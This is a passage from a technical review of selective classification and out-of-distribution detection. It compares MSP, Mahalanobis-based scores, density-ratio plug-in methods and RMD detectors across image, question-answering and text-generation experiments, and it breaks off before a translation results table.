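Most OOD scores, however, were not designed to estimate a ratio of probabilities. For example, the total size of a network's features may be 50 for an image, but that doesn't mean the image is 50 times as common among ID inputs as among OOD inputs. A score's scale doesn't matter when inputs are ranked by that score alone, but in a weighted sum it determines how much the score counts relative to MSP. The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) is better suited to estimating such a ratio because it compares an input's distance from the training data with its distance from a broad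 background collection, and so approximates the logarithm of a density ratio.

Narasimhan and colleagues tested the method with the two scores that SIRC uses, feature size and the Residual. They trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 and tested it on equal numbers of ID and OOD images. They penalized an answer on an OOD image three times as much as a wrong label. The table shows the average penalty per answered input over all abstention rates, so lower is better. The last row shows their second method, which also learns from unlabelled images.

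| Method | House numbers | Places365 (scenes) | LSUN, resized (scenes) | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.318 | 0.337 | 0.392 | 0.350 |
| SIRC, feature size | 0.295 | 0.330 | 0.387 | 0.325 |
| SIRC, Residual | 0.270 | 0.333 | 0.387 | 0.355 |
| Plug-in, feature size | 0.223 | 0.286 | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| Plug-in, Residual | 0.204 | 0.308 | 0.296 | 0.461 |
| Plug-in, learned ratio | 0.289 | 0.305 | 0.187 | 0.249 |

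A plug-in method gives the best result in every column, but which one varies by column, and the wrong one can perform badly. On textures, the weighted sum with the Residual gives the worst result in the table, while SIRC with the same Residual does about as well as MSP.

The plug-in method's advantage over SIRC also depends on the penalty for each kind of mistake. On house numbers, when answering an OOD image and giving a wrong label carried the same penalty, the plug-in method with the Residual had an average penalty of 0.228, against 0.245 for SIRC with the Residual. When the penalty for answering an OOD image was nine times that for a wrong label, the averages were 0.185 and 0.286.

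The plug-in method did less well on ImageNet. With feature size, it was worse than MSP on all eight OOD datasets. With the Residual, it was better than MSP on five. Its cost on photographs of celebrities' faces was 0.145, compared with 0.241 for MSP, but on ImageNet-O its cost was 0.378, compared with 0.325. For a ResNet-50 that classified images into 200 ImageNet classes, the costs on images from similar classes were 0.209 for MSP, 0.204 for SIRC with the Residual, and 0.247 and 0.264 for the two plug-in versions. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that when the density ratio is poorly estimated, their method often does worse than SIRC with the same scores.

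### Estimating the ratio from unlabelled inputs

A deployed system collects evidence about P_out simply by recording the inputs it receives. Nobody has to label them as ID or OOD. If a share π of the recorded inputs is ID, then

P_out(x)/P_in(x) = (P_mix(x)/P_in(x) − π)/(1 − π)

where P_mix is the distribution of the recorded inputs. A classifier can estimate P_mix/P_in by learning to tell recorded inputs from known ID examples. For an image that could only be ID, P_out is zero and P_mix/P_in equals π, so Narasimhan and colleagues estimate π by averaging P_mix/P_in over a set of ID examples.

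The subtraction makes the method sensitive to estimation errors when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose 90% of the recorded inputs are ID and the true density ratio for an image is 5. Then P_mix/P_in is 1.4. If the classifier estimates 1.5 instead, the density ratio comes out as 6, so an error of 0.1 becomes an error of 1. With equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, the same error would only double.

The method also depends on whether future OOD inputs resemble the recorded ones. In the table above, the OOD part of the unlabelled images came from a collection of random photographs. The learned ratio gave the best result on the resized scenes but did much worse than both other plug-in versions on house numbers. In another experiment, only 10% of the unlabelled images were OOD, but they came from the same dataset as the OOD test images. The learned ratio then had the lowest cost of the three plug-in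 methods on five of seven datasets, and its cost was 0.06 to 0.18 below that of MSP on all seven. On OpenImages, though, ODIN, an older OOD detector trained only on ID data, had a lower cost than the learned ratio (0.217 against 0.225).

POSCOD, the method of Franc and colleagues, uses the same kind of data but changes the model that tells the two sets apart. Suppose there are 100 known ID images and 100 recorded ones, of which half are ID. An image that clearly shows a pet could be any of 150 ID images, so the probability that it comes from the known set is 100/150, or 67%. Ordinary logistic regression doesn't have this ceiling and can go up to 100%. POSCOD adds a parameter a to the formula:

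P(known ID set | x) = 1/(1 + a + exp(θ · features of x))

The highest possible value is now 1/(1 + a), which is 67% when a is 0.5. Training fits a together with the weights θ, and the OOD share of the recorded images follows from a. The model is exact if the features of ID and OOD images follow normal distributions with the same covariance, and approximate otherwise.

Franc and colleagues tested POSCOD on a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier, with w = 0.5 and equal numbers of ID and OOD images in the unlabelled data. The table shows the quantity they minimize, averaged over all values of t and multiplied by 100. SSB-Hard and NINCO are near-OOD datasets, and the other three are far-OOD.

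| Method | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 17.43 | 13.50 | 9.27 | 12.26 | 11.05 |
| MSP and Residual, SIRC | 17.50 | 13.43 | 9.20 | 9.54 | 10.62 |
| MSP and Residual, weighted sum | 27.47 | 21.46 | 18.50 | 9.43 | 17.02 |
| POSCOD ratio alone | 14.25 | 16.67 | 12.70 | 13.19 | 15.65 |
| MSP and POSCOD ratio, SIRC | 14.27 | 12.67 | 8.02 | 10.50 | 9.75 |
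| MSP and POSCOD ratio, weighted sum | 6.37 | 7.44 | 4.16 | 4.38 | 6.48 |

The last row is 41% to 64% below MSP, with large gains even on the near-OOD datasets. These gains require both scores, since the ratio alone is worse than MSP on four of the five datasets. They also depend on the formula, since SIRC gains much less from the same ratio. The weighted sum still needs a good ratio, because using the Residual instead makes it far worse than MSP on every dataset except textures.

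Most of the gain comes from training on OOD examples. The weighted sum still scored between 5.15 and 8.83 with ordinary logistic regression in place of the corrected model. POSCOD was trained on half of the images in each OOD dataset and tested on the other half, while MSP and the Residual were trained on none. The table shows how much recorded inputs help when future OOD inputs come from the same source, but it doesn't cover the mismatch that Narasimhan and colleagues tested.

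To check the theorem about the weighted sum more directly, Franc and colleagues also estimated the ratio from OOD images that they had separated from the ID ones. They then chose the parameters for each formula that performed best on the test data. The weighted sum beat SIRC on four datasets, but SIRC was slightly ahead on NINCO, at 6.61 against 6.67 (lower is better). The theorem assumes the true ratio, so this result doesn't contradict it. With parameters that don't depend on test data, the weighted sum beat SIRC on all five datasets, by 1.2 to 7.1 points.

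POSCOD's lead shrinks when OOD images matter less or are rarer. With w = 0.1, which puts most of the weight on the classifier's own errors, SIRC with the POSCOD ratio matched the weighted sum on SSB-Hard and beat it on NINCO (8.10 against 8.32). When only 10% of the unlabelled images were OOD, the weighted sum scored 17.20 on SSB-Hard, almost the same as MSP. On iNaturalist it still scored 4.54, about half of MSP's 9.27, presumably because plants are easier to distinguish from ImageNet's classes.

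The method can fail even with plenty of OOD images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the weighted sum with the POSCOD ratio scored 8.93, worse than MSP (6.70) and a simple score based on the distance to the nearest training images (5.41). The same weighted sum scored 3.66 with a ratio learned from separated OOD images, so the estimated ratio caused the failure.

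## Does detecting unfamiliar inputs help catch wrong answers?

The optimal rule for SCOD counts every answer to an OOD input as an error. This is right for the car sent to the pet classifier, but not always for the cartoon cat. Even where it is right, a real OOD score may add little information beyond the softmax confidence. Experiments on whether OOD detection helps catch wrong answers have produced different results, depending largely on which unfamiliar inputs they include.

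### Questions from new sources

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested a case in which many answers to unfamiliar inputs are right. They trained the language model BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions that the model answers by picking out a span of words from a given passage. They then tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other datasets, which included questions about trivia and news articles. BERT correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions and an average of 39% of the questions from the other datasets, with a range of 18% to 48% across those datasets.

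Besides MSP, they tried an error predictor, which they call a calibrator. It is a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and it estimates whether BERT's answer is right from the five highest softmax probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from another dataset, never the one that supplied the unfamiliar test questions. They also trained an outlier detector, a random forest with the same inputs and training questions, to predict whether a question came from SQuAD.

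The table averages the results over all 20 ways of choosing one dataset for training and another for testing.

| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Area under the risk-coverage curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2% | 21.1% | 20.5 |
| Outlier detector | 37.9% | 14.3% | 24.2 |
| Error predictor, trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% | 19.3 |
| Error predictor, trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% | 18.5 |
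| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% | 9.6 |

At 80% accuracy, coverage was 18 points lower when the system predicted where a question came from instead of whether its answer was correct. Even a perfect outlier detector would not have closed the gap. If it ranked every SQuAD question above every other question, but ordered the questions within each group randomly, the system could answer all the SQuAD questions and a few others at 80% accuracy, for a coverage of about 51%. At 90% accuracy it could answer almost nothing, because BERT gets only 81% of SQuAD questions right.

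MSP falls short because BERT's accuracy at a given confidence depends on where the question comes from. At an MSP of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time elsewhere. Ranking all the questions together by MSP can therefore place an unfamiliar question above a SQuAD question that BERT is more likely to get right. The error predictor partly corrects this. At 80% accuracy, both methods answered about the same number of unfamiliar questions, roughly 18% of the whole test set, but the error predictor answered more SQuAD questions, 38% of the test set compared with about 30% for MSP.

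Information about the source therefore helps when the system uses it to predict errors. Passage length differs a lot between datasets, and removing it from the error predictor's inputs lowered coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%. Removing the softmax probabilities instead lowered coverage to 24.6%. The error predictor's advantage over MSP nearly disappeared when all or none of the test questions came from SQuAD, because there was no mixture of sources to correct for.

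The predictor gained most when its training data resembled the new source. TriviaQA and SearchQA both use snippets of web pages, and training on either one helped with the other. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Some of the remaining errors may be artifacts of the scoring, which required an exact match with a reference answer. Kamath and colleagues inspected 100 confident errors on TriviaQA by a predictor trained with NewsQA, and judged that 62 were valid alternative answers or slightly different spans.

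A model can also fail on questions that look familiar. A later version of SQuAD adds questions that the passage doesn't answer, written to look like the answerable ones. A model trained on the original version always gives an answer, so it gets all the added questions wrong. When Kamath and colleagues used the error predictor to identify these questions, it scored 54.0%, barely above the 48.9% from always predicting the more common case.

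### Softmax on different kinds of shift

Jaeger and colleagues compared image-classification methods from four research areas: OOD detection, misclassification detection, selective classification and uncertainty estimation. They used AURC to score how well each method caught the classifier's failures. The tests covered ordinary ID images, known classes with a changed appearance, and new classes.

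The table gives AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The largest logit and the Mahalanobis distance are OOD detection scores. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary in each direction. The figures are comparable only within a row, because the share of wrong answers differs between tests.

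| Training data | Test images | MSP | Largest logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | same source | 86.1 | 111 | 188 |
| Wildlife photographs | new classes | 267 | 271 | 360 |
| CIFAR-100 | same source | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | new varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| CIFAR-100 | corrupted images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
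| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 456 | 452 | 470 |
| House numbers | new digits | 147 | 146 | 124 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-100 | 53.2 | 52.0 | 49.2 |

MSP is best in every row where the classes are known. With new classes, at least one OOD score beats it in four rows out of five. Jaeger and colleagues say that OOD methods lead on far-OOD images but not on near-OOD ones, except for the Mahalanobis distance on new digits. Their results are slightly better for OOD detection than that summary implies, because the Mahalanobis distance also beats MSP when a CIFAR-100 classifier receives CIFAR-10 images. However, it does much worse than MSP on new classes of wildlife.

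The new-class tests also favour OOD scores in one respect. To concentrate on new classes, Jaeger and colleagues removed the ID images that the classifier had mislabelled. The tests therefore don't penalise an OOD score that ranks those images highly, though this would count against it in a deployed system.

Across the study, either plain MSP or MSP averaged over Monte Carlo dropout runs was best or close to best on everything except new classes. Three methods that learn a confidence score during training generally did not improve on them. With a convolutional network on wildlife photographs, these three methods had AURCs between 96 and 143, compared with 62 for MSP.

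Rounding may cause some published comparisons to understate MSP's performance. Computers usually store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, and a very confident network produces many that round to exactly 1, so MSP can't rank those predictions against each other. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, MSP's AUROC for detecting errors was 0.859 in 32-bit precision and 0.949 in 64-bit. A new score that seems to beat MSP by a few points could be ahead only because of this rounding.

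### Why a classifier can miss an unfamiliar input

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that the usual OOD scores don't measure whether an input is OOD. Softmax and logit scores reflect uncertainty about the label, and feature-based scores measure how unusual the network's representation of the input is. Training doesn't encourage a network to learn features beyond those that help it tell its own classes apart, so a completely new kind of image can still produce ordinary features.

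A network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy. When it was shown dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from in-distribution images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

Li, Lu and colleagues' strongest experiment measures how well a feature-based detector could do if it were trained on the OOD images. They took networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to the features of both ID and OOD images. On ImageNet-OOD, a near-OOD dataset, the oracle's AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect score of 1, even with a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet images. Real detectors did worse than the oracle. They call the oracle's shortfall irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might reduce it.

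Much of the remaining gap came from features that were irrelevant to the particular OOD dataset. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but directions chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. The network contains the necessary information, but selecting it requires knowing what kind of input will arrive. This agrees with the theorem that ID data alone are not enough for SCOD.

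Some of the evidence against OOD scores doesn't show that they are bad at detecting errors. Low confidence on an ID photograph of several objects is a mistake in OOD detection, but it may be reasonable if the classifier often mislabels such photographs. In an experiment on text, a language model was trained on Multi-NLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At a threshold that accepted 95% of Multi-NLI examples, it also accepted over 95% of examples from another dataset, SNLI. This counts as a failure of OOD detection, but SNLI uses the same three labels, so many of those answers may have been right. The dogs are a clearer failure, because the classifier can't label any of them correctly.

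Training a network to recognize unfamiliar inputs can also cause new errors. Outlier exposure trains the network to be uncertain on a set of out-of-distribution images. In a test on CIFAR-10, this improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of familiar classes whose appearance had changed.

Li, Lu and colleagues also put MSP and the Mahalanobis distance on the same scale and added them. The sum improved OOD detection on textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

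### A separate threshold for each score

Li, Sha and colleagues set separate thresholds on the OOD score and the ID confidence score instead of adding the scores, and their system answers only if an input passes both. Under the optimal two-part rule, by contrast, high confidence can make up for an input being slightly unfamiliar.

They propose two measures for such systems, DS-F1 and DS-AURC, where DS stands for double scoring. DS-F1 starts from these quantities:

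precision = right answers / all answers

recall = right answers / all ID inputs

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

This simplifies to

F1 = 2 · right answers / (all answers + all ID inputs)

DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves on the evaluation data. For a classifier with accuracy a, accepting only the right answers would give a DS-F1 of 2a/(1 + a).

DS-AURC averages selective risk over all levels of coverage, where coverage is calculated over ID inputs. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk at each level. Both measures count every answer to an OOD input as an error.

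The main tests used the OpenOOD benchmark and two classifiers, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 (77.3% accuracy) and a transformer trained on ImageNet (81.8% accuracy). The ID score was always MSP. The table shows a few of the OOD scores that Li, Sha and colleagues combined with MSP. F1 is a percentage, and AURC is multiplied by 1,000. Gram measures how unusual the correlations among a network's features are.

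| Training data | Scores | DS-F1, near-OOD | DS-F1, far-OOD | DS-AURC, near-OOD | DS-AURC, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | MSP alone | 67.42 | 57.03 | 202.4 | 367.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP and GradNorm | 67.45 | 57.05 | 201.1 | 365.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP and nearest neighbours | 67.67 | 58.26 | 197.3 | 334.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP and Gram | 67.42 | 59.16 | 201.1 | 313.1 |
| ImageNet | MSP alone | 70.55 | 79.05 | 241.4 | 98.1 |
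| ImageNet | MSP and GradNorm | 70.55 | 79.05 | 240.8 | 97.8 |
| ImageNet | MSP and nearest neighbours | 70.55 | 79.10 | 229.3 | 79.1 |
| ImageNet | MSP and Mahalanobis | 70.56 | 79.26 | 226.2 | 77.3 |

Even the best combinations score well below a perfect filter, which would have a DS-F1 of 87% on CIFAR-100 and 90% on ImageNet. The best OOD score lowered DS-AURC by 15% for CIFAR-100 and 21% for ImageNet on far-OOD images, but by only 3% and 6% on near-OOD images.

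This pattern may depend on the network. DINOv3 is a larger pretrained transformer that reached 86.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Adding ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values before the network calculates its logits, raised DINOv3's DS-F1 about as much on near-OOD images (from 75.42 to 76.82) as on far-OOD images (from 84.38 to 85.33).

### How much of the gain is built in

Adding a score can't make DS-F1 or DS-AURC worse. If the score is useless, the evaluator can set its threshold low enough to accept everything, which leaves the original system unchanged. An improvement in these measures is therefore weak evidence by itself that the score is useful.

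The ten-prediction example shows how chance can raise F1. With a single threshold, the best choice is to refuse only the tenth answer, which leaves nine answers, seven of them right, and an F1 of 14/19, or 0.74. Suppose each input also gets a random number as a second score. Two of the nine accepted answers are wrong, so there is a 2/9 chance that one of them has the lowest random number. If so, a threshold just above that number refuses it and raises F1 to 14/18, or 0.78. If a right answer has the lowest number, the evaluator can ignore the random score.

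Chance gains from searching over pairs of thresholds matter less on a test set of thousands of images. GradNorm is a poor score on its own, with an F1 of 47.95 on far-OOD images for the CIFAR-100 classifier, and adding it to MSP raised DS-F1 by only 0.02 points. If the search produced large gains by chance, adding GradNorm should have produced one too.

Fitting the thresholds to the OOD data in the test gives the evaluator a bigger advantage. Li, Sha and colleagues checked this with a CIFAR-100 classifier, MSP and ReAct. They chose thresholds on held-out data with CIFAR-10 as the OOD source, then tested them with MNIST instead. For comparison, they also chose the best thresholds for the test data.

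| Data used to choose thresholds | F1, MSP | F1, ReAct | F1, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data, with CIFAR-10 | 24.4 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| Test data, with MNIST | 27.2 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

Using both scores beats MSP alone by 4.7 points when the thresholds are fitted to the test data, but by 1.6 points when they come from held-out data, so about two thirds of the gain disappears. The lead over ReAct, the better of the two scores when used alone, shrinks only from 1.6 points to 1.1. Two scores still worked better than one, but this comparison covers one pair of scores and one change of OOD source, and the fraction of the gain that remains could be quite different elsewhere. The main results have a further advantage because Li, Sha and colleagues also used OOD examples to tune the settings of the OOD scores.

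One of their comparisons contradicts the definitions. DS-F1 on near-OOD images is 67.46 with MSP as the ID score and ViM as the OOD score, but 47.25 with the roles swapped. An input has to pass both thresholds, so swapping the roles can't change which inputs the system could accept, and neither result should be below the 67.42 for MSP alone. The program probably didn't try a suitable range of thresholds for ViM, so the comparison doesn't show that ViM is a poor ID score, although other studies do.

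A better training method helped more than adding an OOD score. Li, Sha and colleagues propose SURE+, which trains a network on the original images, blends of them, and images mixed with textures. It also averages the network's weights during training and favours solutions that remain accurate when the weights change slightly. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With SURE+, MSP alone had a DS-F1 of 70.67 on near-OOD images and 61.35 on far-OOD images, better than the ordinary network achieved with any pair of scores. Adding Gram raised the far-OOD result to 64.76 but left the near-OOD result unchanged.

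### Measuring what softmax leaves out

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, looked for information in a network's features that would improve on MSP for catching errors. They focused on images of known classes whose appearance had changed. They ran 77 tests on each of five ImageNet classifiers: 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, a set of natural photographs that classifiers find difficult, and a set of drawings and other renditions.

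The table gives the average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones on three of the classifiers. CANARY is the method Shin and Kim propose.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.504 | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
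| ViM | 0.707 | 0.776 | 0.754 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

All four OOD scores are worse than MSP at detecting wrong answers on all three networks. On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis distance is worse than guessing, which means wrong answers tended to look more familiar than right ones.

A distance that works well on its own may still add little to MSP, because both can reflect how clearly an image belongs to one class. Shin and Kim raised the distance's AUROC by 5.6 points by measuring how far an image was from training images of its predicted class instead of from all training images. The gain was only about 0.2 points once they combined the distance with MSP.

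CANARY tries to isolate the part that MSP doesn't already contain. It removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most, since these mainly separate the classes. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance to the 100th-nearest training image that the network correctly assigned to the predicted class. It then converts this distance and MSP to percentiles, with higher values for more typical images, and combines them:

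score = w · ln(MSP percentile) + (1 − w) · ln(distance percentile)

The weight w was between 0.70 and 0.95, so MSP dominates. Shin and Kim chose it using ID images alone.

CANARY matched or beat MSP on excess AURC in 382 of 385 tests. The gains were small, and largest for the networks with the weakest MSP rankings. Excess AURC fell by 11% on EfficientNet-B4 and by less than 1% on ViT-B/16. The tests provide less independent evidence than the count of 382 suggests, because 75 of the 77 tests for each network use corrupted versions of the same images.

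CANARY measures whether an image is unusual for the label the network gave it, which is closer to checking whether the label is right than a general test of unfamiliarity is. It still can't catch an error when the image's features are typical of the wrong class, such as when a dog's features fall among those of cats.

### What each side can claim

Much of the disagreement arises because studies differ in how often the model is right on unfamiliar inputs. In the experiments by Kamath and colleagues, it was right on 39% of them, so refusing them all discarded many correct answers. In OpenOOD, every OOD image belongs to a class that the classifier doesn't know, so refusing it is always correct.

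Supporters of OOD detection can claim that it adds useful information when some inputs have no right answer among the available labels, especially if those inputs are far-OOD, and that evidence of unfamiliarity improves a confidence score when a model learns to use it to predict errors. Critics can claim that an OOD score is a poor replacement for MSP when the classes are familiar, and that using both often helps only slightly for near-OOD inputs.

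None of these experiments combined ordinary ID inputs, familiar classes with a changed appearance and new classes in one test with thresholds fixed in advance. A deployed classifier may receive all three, and their proportions would affect whether a separate OOD score is worth the extra refusals.

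## Ren et al. (2023): detecting unfamiliar inputs in summarization and translation

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a summarization model that was trained on BBC news articles and then given articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The model wrote "All images are copyrighted" as its summary of two of them, one about a man in Kansas City who fled from the police and jumped into a creek, and the other about a man in Dorset who found a skull-shaped crisp. Human raters gave both summaries the lowest possible score. The sentence is probably boilerplate that the model learned from BBC pages with photographs.

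Ren and colleagues call this a common failure and presented a detector for such inputs at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023. Unlike a classifier, which can only choose among its labels, a text generator can write anything, and each mistake becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next word.

### Perplexity as a confidence score

A conditional language model writes an output text y for a given input text x, such as a summary of an article. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, a softmax layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the input and the output so far. The model adds one token to the output and repeats the step until the text is complete. The probability of an output with T tokens is therefore a product:

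p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁, x)

Longer texts have lower probabilities simply because they multiply more numbers below 1. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens, x))

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.36. The cube root of 0.36 is 0.71, which is the typical probability per token. The perplexity is one divided by that, or 1.41. A model certain of every token would have a perplexity of 1.

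Perplexity is the counterpart of MSP because a text generator is a classifier that repeatedly chooses a token. If the output is one token and the model picks the most probable one, perplexity is exactly 1/MSP. When perplexity is used as an OOD score, it should be higher for less familiar inputs. But it only measures the probability the model assigns to its own words. For example, once a model has written "All images are", it may assign the next word a probability close to 1 whatever the article is about.

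### Measuring distance from the training data

The detector that Ren and colleagues propose uses the vectors that the model computes anyway. Their models have an encoder, which turns each input token into a vector, and a decoder, which produces a vector for each output token. The average of the encoder's final vectors is the input embedding, and the average of the decoder's final vectors is the output embedding. The input version of the detector then works as follows:

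1. Compute the input embeddings of many training examples and fit a Gaussian (a multidimensional bell curve) to them, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
2. Do the same for a broad background collection, which gives a second Gaussian with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀.
3. For a new input with embedding z, compute its Mahalanobis distance (MD) from each Gaussian.
4. Subtract the background distance from the training distance to get the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD).

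In symbols,

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

In one dimension, MD is the squared number of standard deviations between z and the mean. In higher dimensions, the covariance matrix also adjusts for correlations between features. A higher RMD means a less familiar input.

The output version uses output embeddings in the same way. Its training Gaussian comes from reference texts, such as the summaries supplied with the BBC articles, but the background collection has no reference summaries, so Ren and colleagues use outputs generated by the model for the background Gaussian. These outputs may contain the mistakes that the model makes on unfamiliar inputs, which should increase the contrast with the references.

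Ren and others introduced RMD for classifiers in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021). That version fits a Gaussian to each class and a background Gaussian to the whole training set, ignoring class labels. The new version needs outside data because a text generator has no classes, so the two Gaussians would be identical and RMD would always be zero.

### RMD as a density ratio

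The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus half the Mahalanobis distance, and the constant depends on the covariance matrix. Subtracting one such logarithm from another gives

log(P₀(z)/P_in(z)) = ½ · RMD(z) + ½ · log(|Σ|/|Σ₀|)

where P₀ and P_in are the background and training densities and |Σ| is the determinant of Σ. Rearranged,

RMD(z) = 2 · log(P₀(z)/P_in(z)) + log(|Σ₀|/|Σ|)

The last term is the same for every input, so RMD ranks inputs by the ratio of background density to training density. This is the density ratio from the optimal SCOD rule, with the background collection in place of the real OOD source.

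Suppose embeddings have one dimension. The training data have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the background has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Embedding z | MD | Background MD | RMD | Background density / training density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 9 | −5 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2.24 |

The first and last inputs are equally far from the training mean, so they have the same MD. Their RMDs differ because only the last one lies towards the background. The constant here is log 4, or 1.39. For the last input, 2 · log 2.24 is 1.61, and adding 1.39 gives the RMD of 3.

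Ren and colleagues read a negative RMD as a sign that an input is relatively close to the training data, and a positive one as a sign that it is OOD. But the constant makes zero an arbitrary dividing line. In the example, an RMD of zero corresponds to a density ratio of 0.5. In the 512-dimensional embeddings of their translation model, a background with twice the standard deviation in every direction would shift RMD by about 710. The shift doesn't affect the AUROC, but anyone deploying the detector should set the threshold on held-out data.

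The subtraction helps most with near-OOD inputs, which share many features with the training data. Ordinary variation in those features can hide the few that differ. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) describes the method as a likelihood ratio. It also shows that, for images, differences in the overall size of feature vectors make detection with the plain distance worse.

### Logistic regression on the same embeddings

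Ren and colleagues already had embeddings of both training and background data, so they also trained a logistic regression to tell the two apart. Its OOD score is the logit, the estimated log odds that an embedding comes from the background data.

The two methods are closely related. With equal numbers of examples from both groups, the true log odds equal the logarithm of the density ratio, which is half of RMD plus a constant. If both Gaussians have the same covariance, the squared terms cancel, leaving a weighted sum of the features, which is the form logistic regression assumes. In the one-dimensional example, RMD becomes z² − (z − 4)² = 8z − 16 when both standard deviations are 1. If the covariances differ, the squared terms remain, so RMD's boundaries can be curved.

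### Results for summarization

For summarization, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned PEGASUS, a large pretrained Transformer, on xsum, a collection of BBC articles with very short summaries. They fitted the Gaussians to 10,000 examples each from xsum and C4, a large crawl of English web pages.

Two of the test datasets, CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom (which covers 38 publications), contain news from other publishers and count as near-OOD. The far-OOD datasets are personal stories from Reddit and two sets of casual conversations, ForumSum and SAMSum. Consistent with this split, both news datasets had much more overlap with xsum in their word sequences than the others did.

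The table gives the AUROC for separating each dataset from xsum test articles. The NLI score comes from a separate model that predicts whether the summary follows from the article.

| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit stories | ForumSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| NLI score | 0.440 | 0.469 | 0.709 | 0.638 | 0.743 |
| Input MD | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
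| Input RMD | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Input logistic regression | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Output MD | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Output RMD | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Output logistic regression | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

Perplexity detects Reddit stories reasonably well but does worse than random guessing on CNN/DailyMail articles. The model's summaries of those articles tended to have lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles. Averaging perplexity over ten Monte Carlo dropout runs raised the AUROC only to 0.497 and took ten times the computation. An energy score averaged over tokens reached 0.460.

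All the embedding scores do well on far-OOD inputs, so the near-OOD columns are more useful for comparing them. Subtracting the background distance raises the input AUROC on CNN/DailyMail from 0.651 to 0.828, but the output AUROC only from 0.944 to 0.958. Ren and colleagues suggest that output embeddings work well for summarization because a bad summary, such as one that repeats itself or ignores the article, looks very different from a reference summary.

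Logistic regression has the highest AUROC on both news datasets, but the choice of background data may help it. C4 probably includes pages from news sites other than the BBC, so the regression was probably trained on examples much like the test articles. A near-OOD source missing from the background data could be harder to detect.

The input score can also show which part of a text is unfamiliar. Ren and colleagues removed one sentence at a time from a news article and recalculated the score. The sentences that lowered the score when removed were tweets with emojis that had ended up in the article's text.

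### Results for translation and the legal exception

For translation, Ren and colleagues trained a smaller Transformer on English–French sentence pairs from WMT15, a translation competition. They fitted the Gaussians to 100,000 pairs each from WMT15 and ParaCrawl, a web crawl of translated sentences. The test data were three other WMT sets, five specialized collections and MTNT, a set of noisy Reddit comments.

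The second column below measures how much each test set overlaps with the training data. It combines the shares of the test set's distinct one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a sample of the training source. The other columns are AUROCs.

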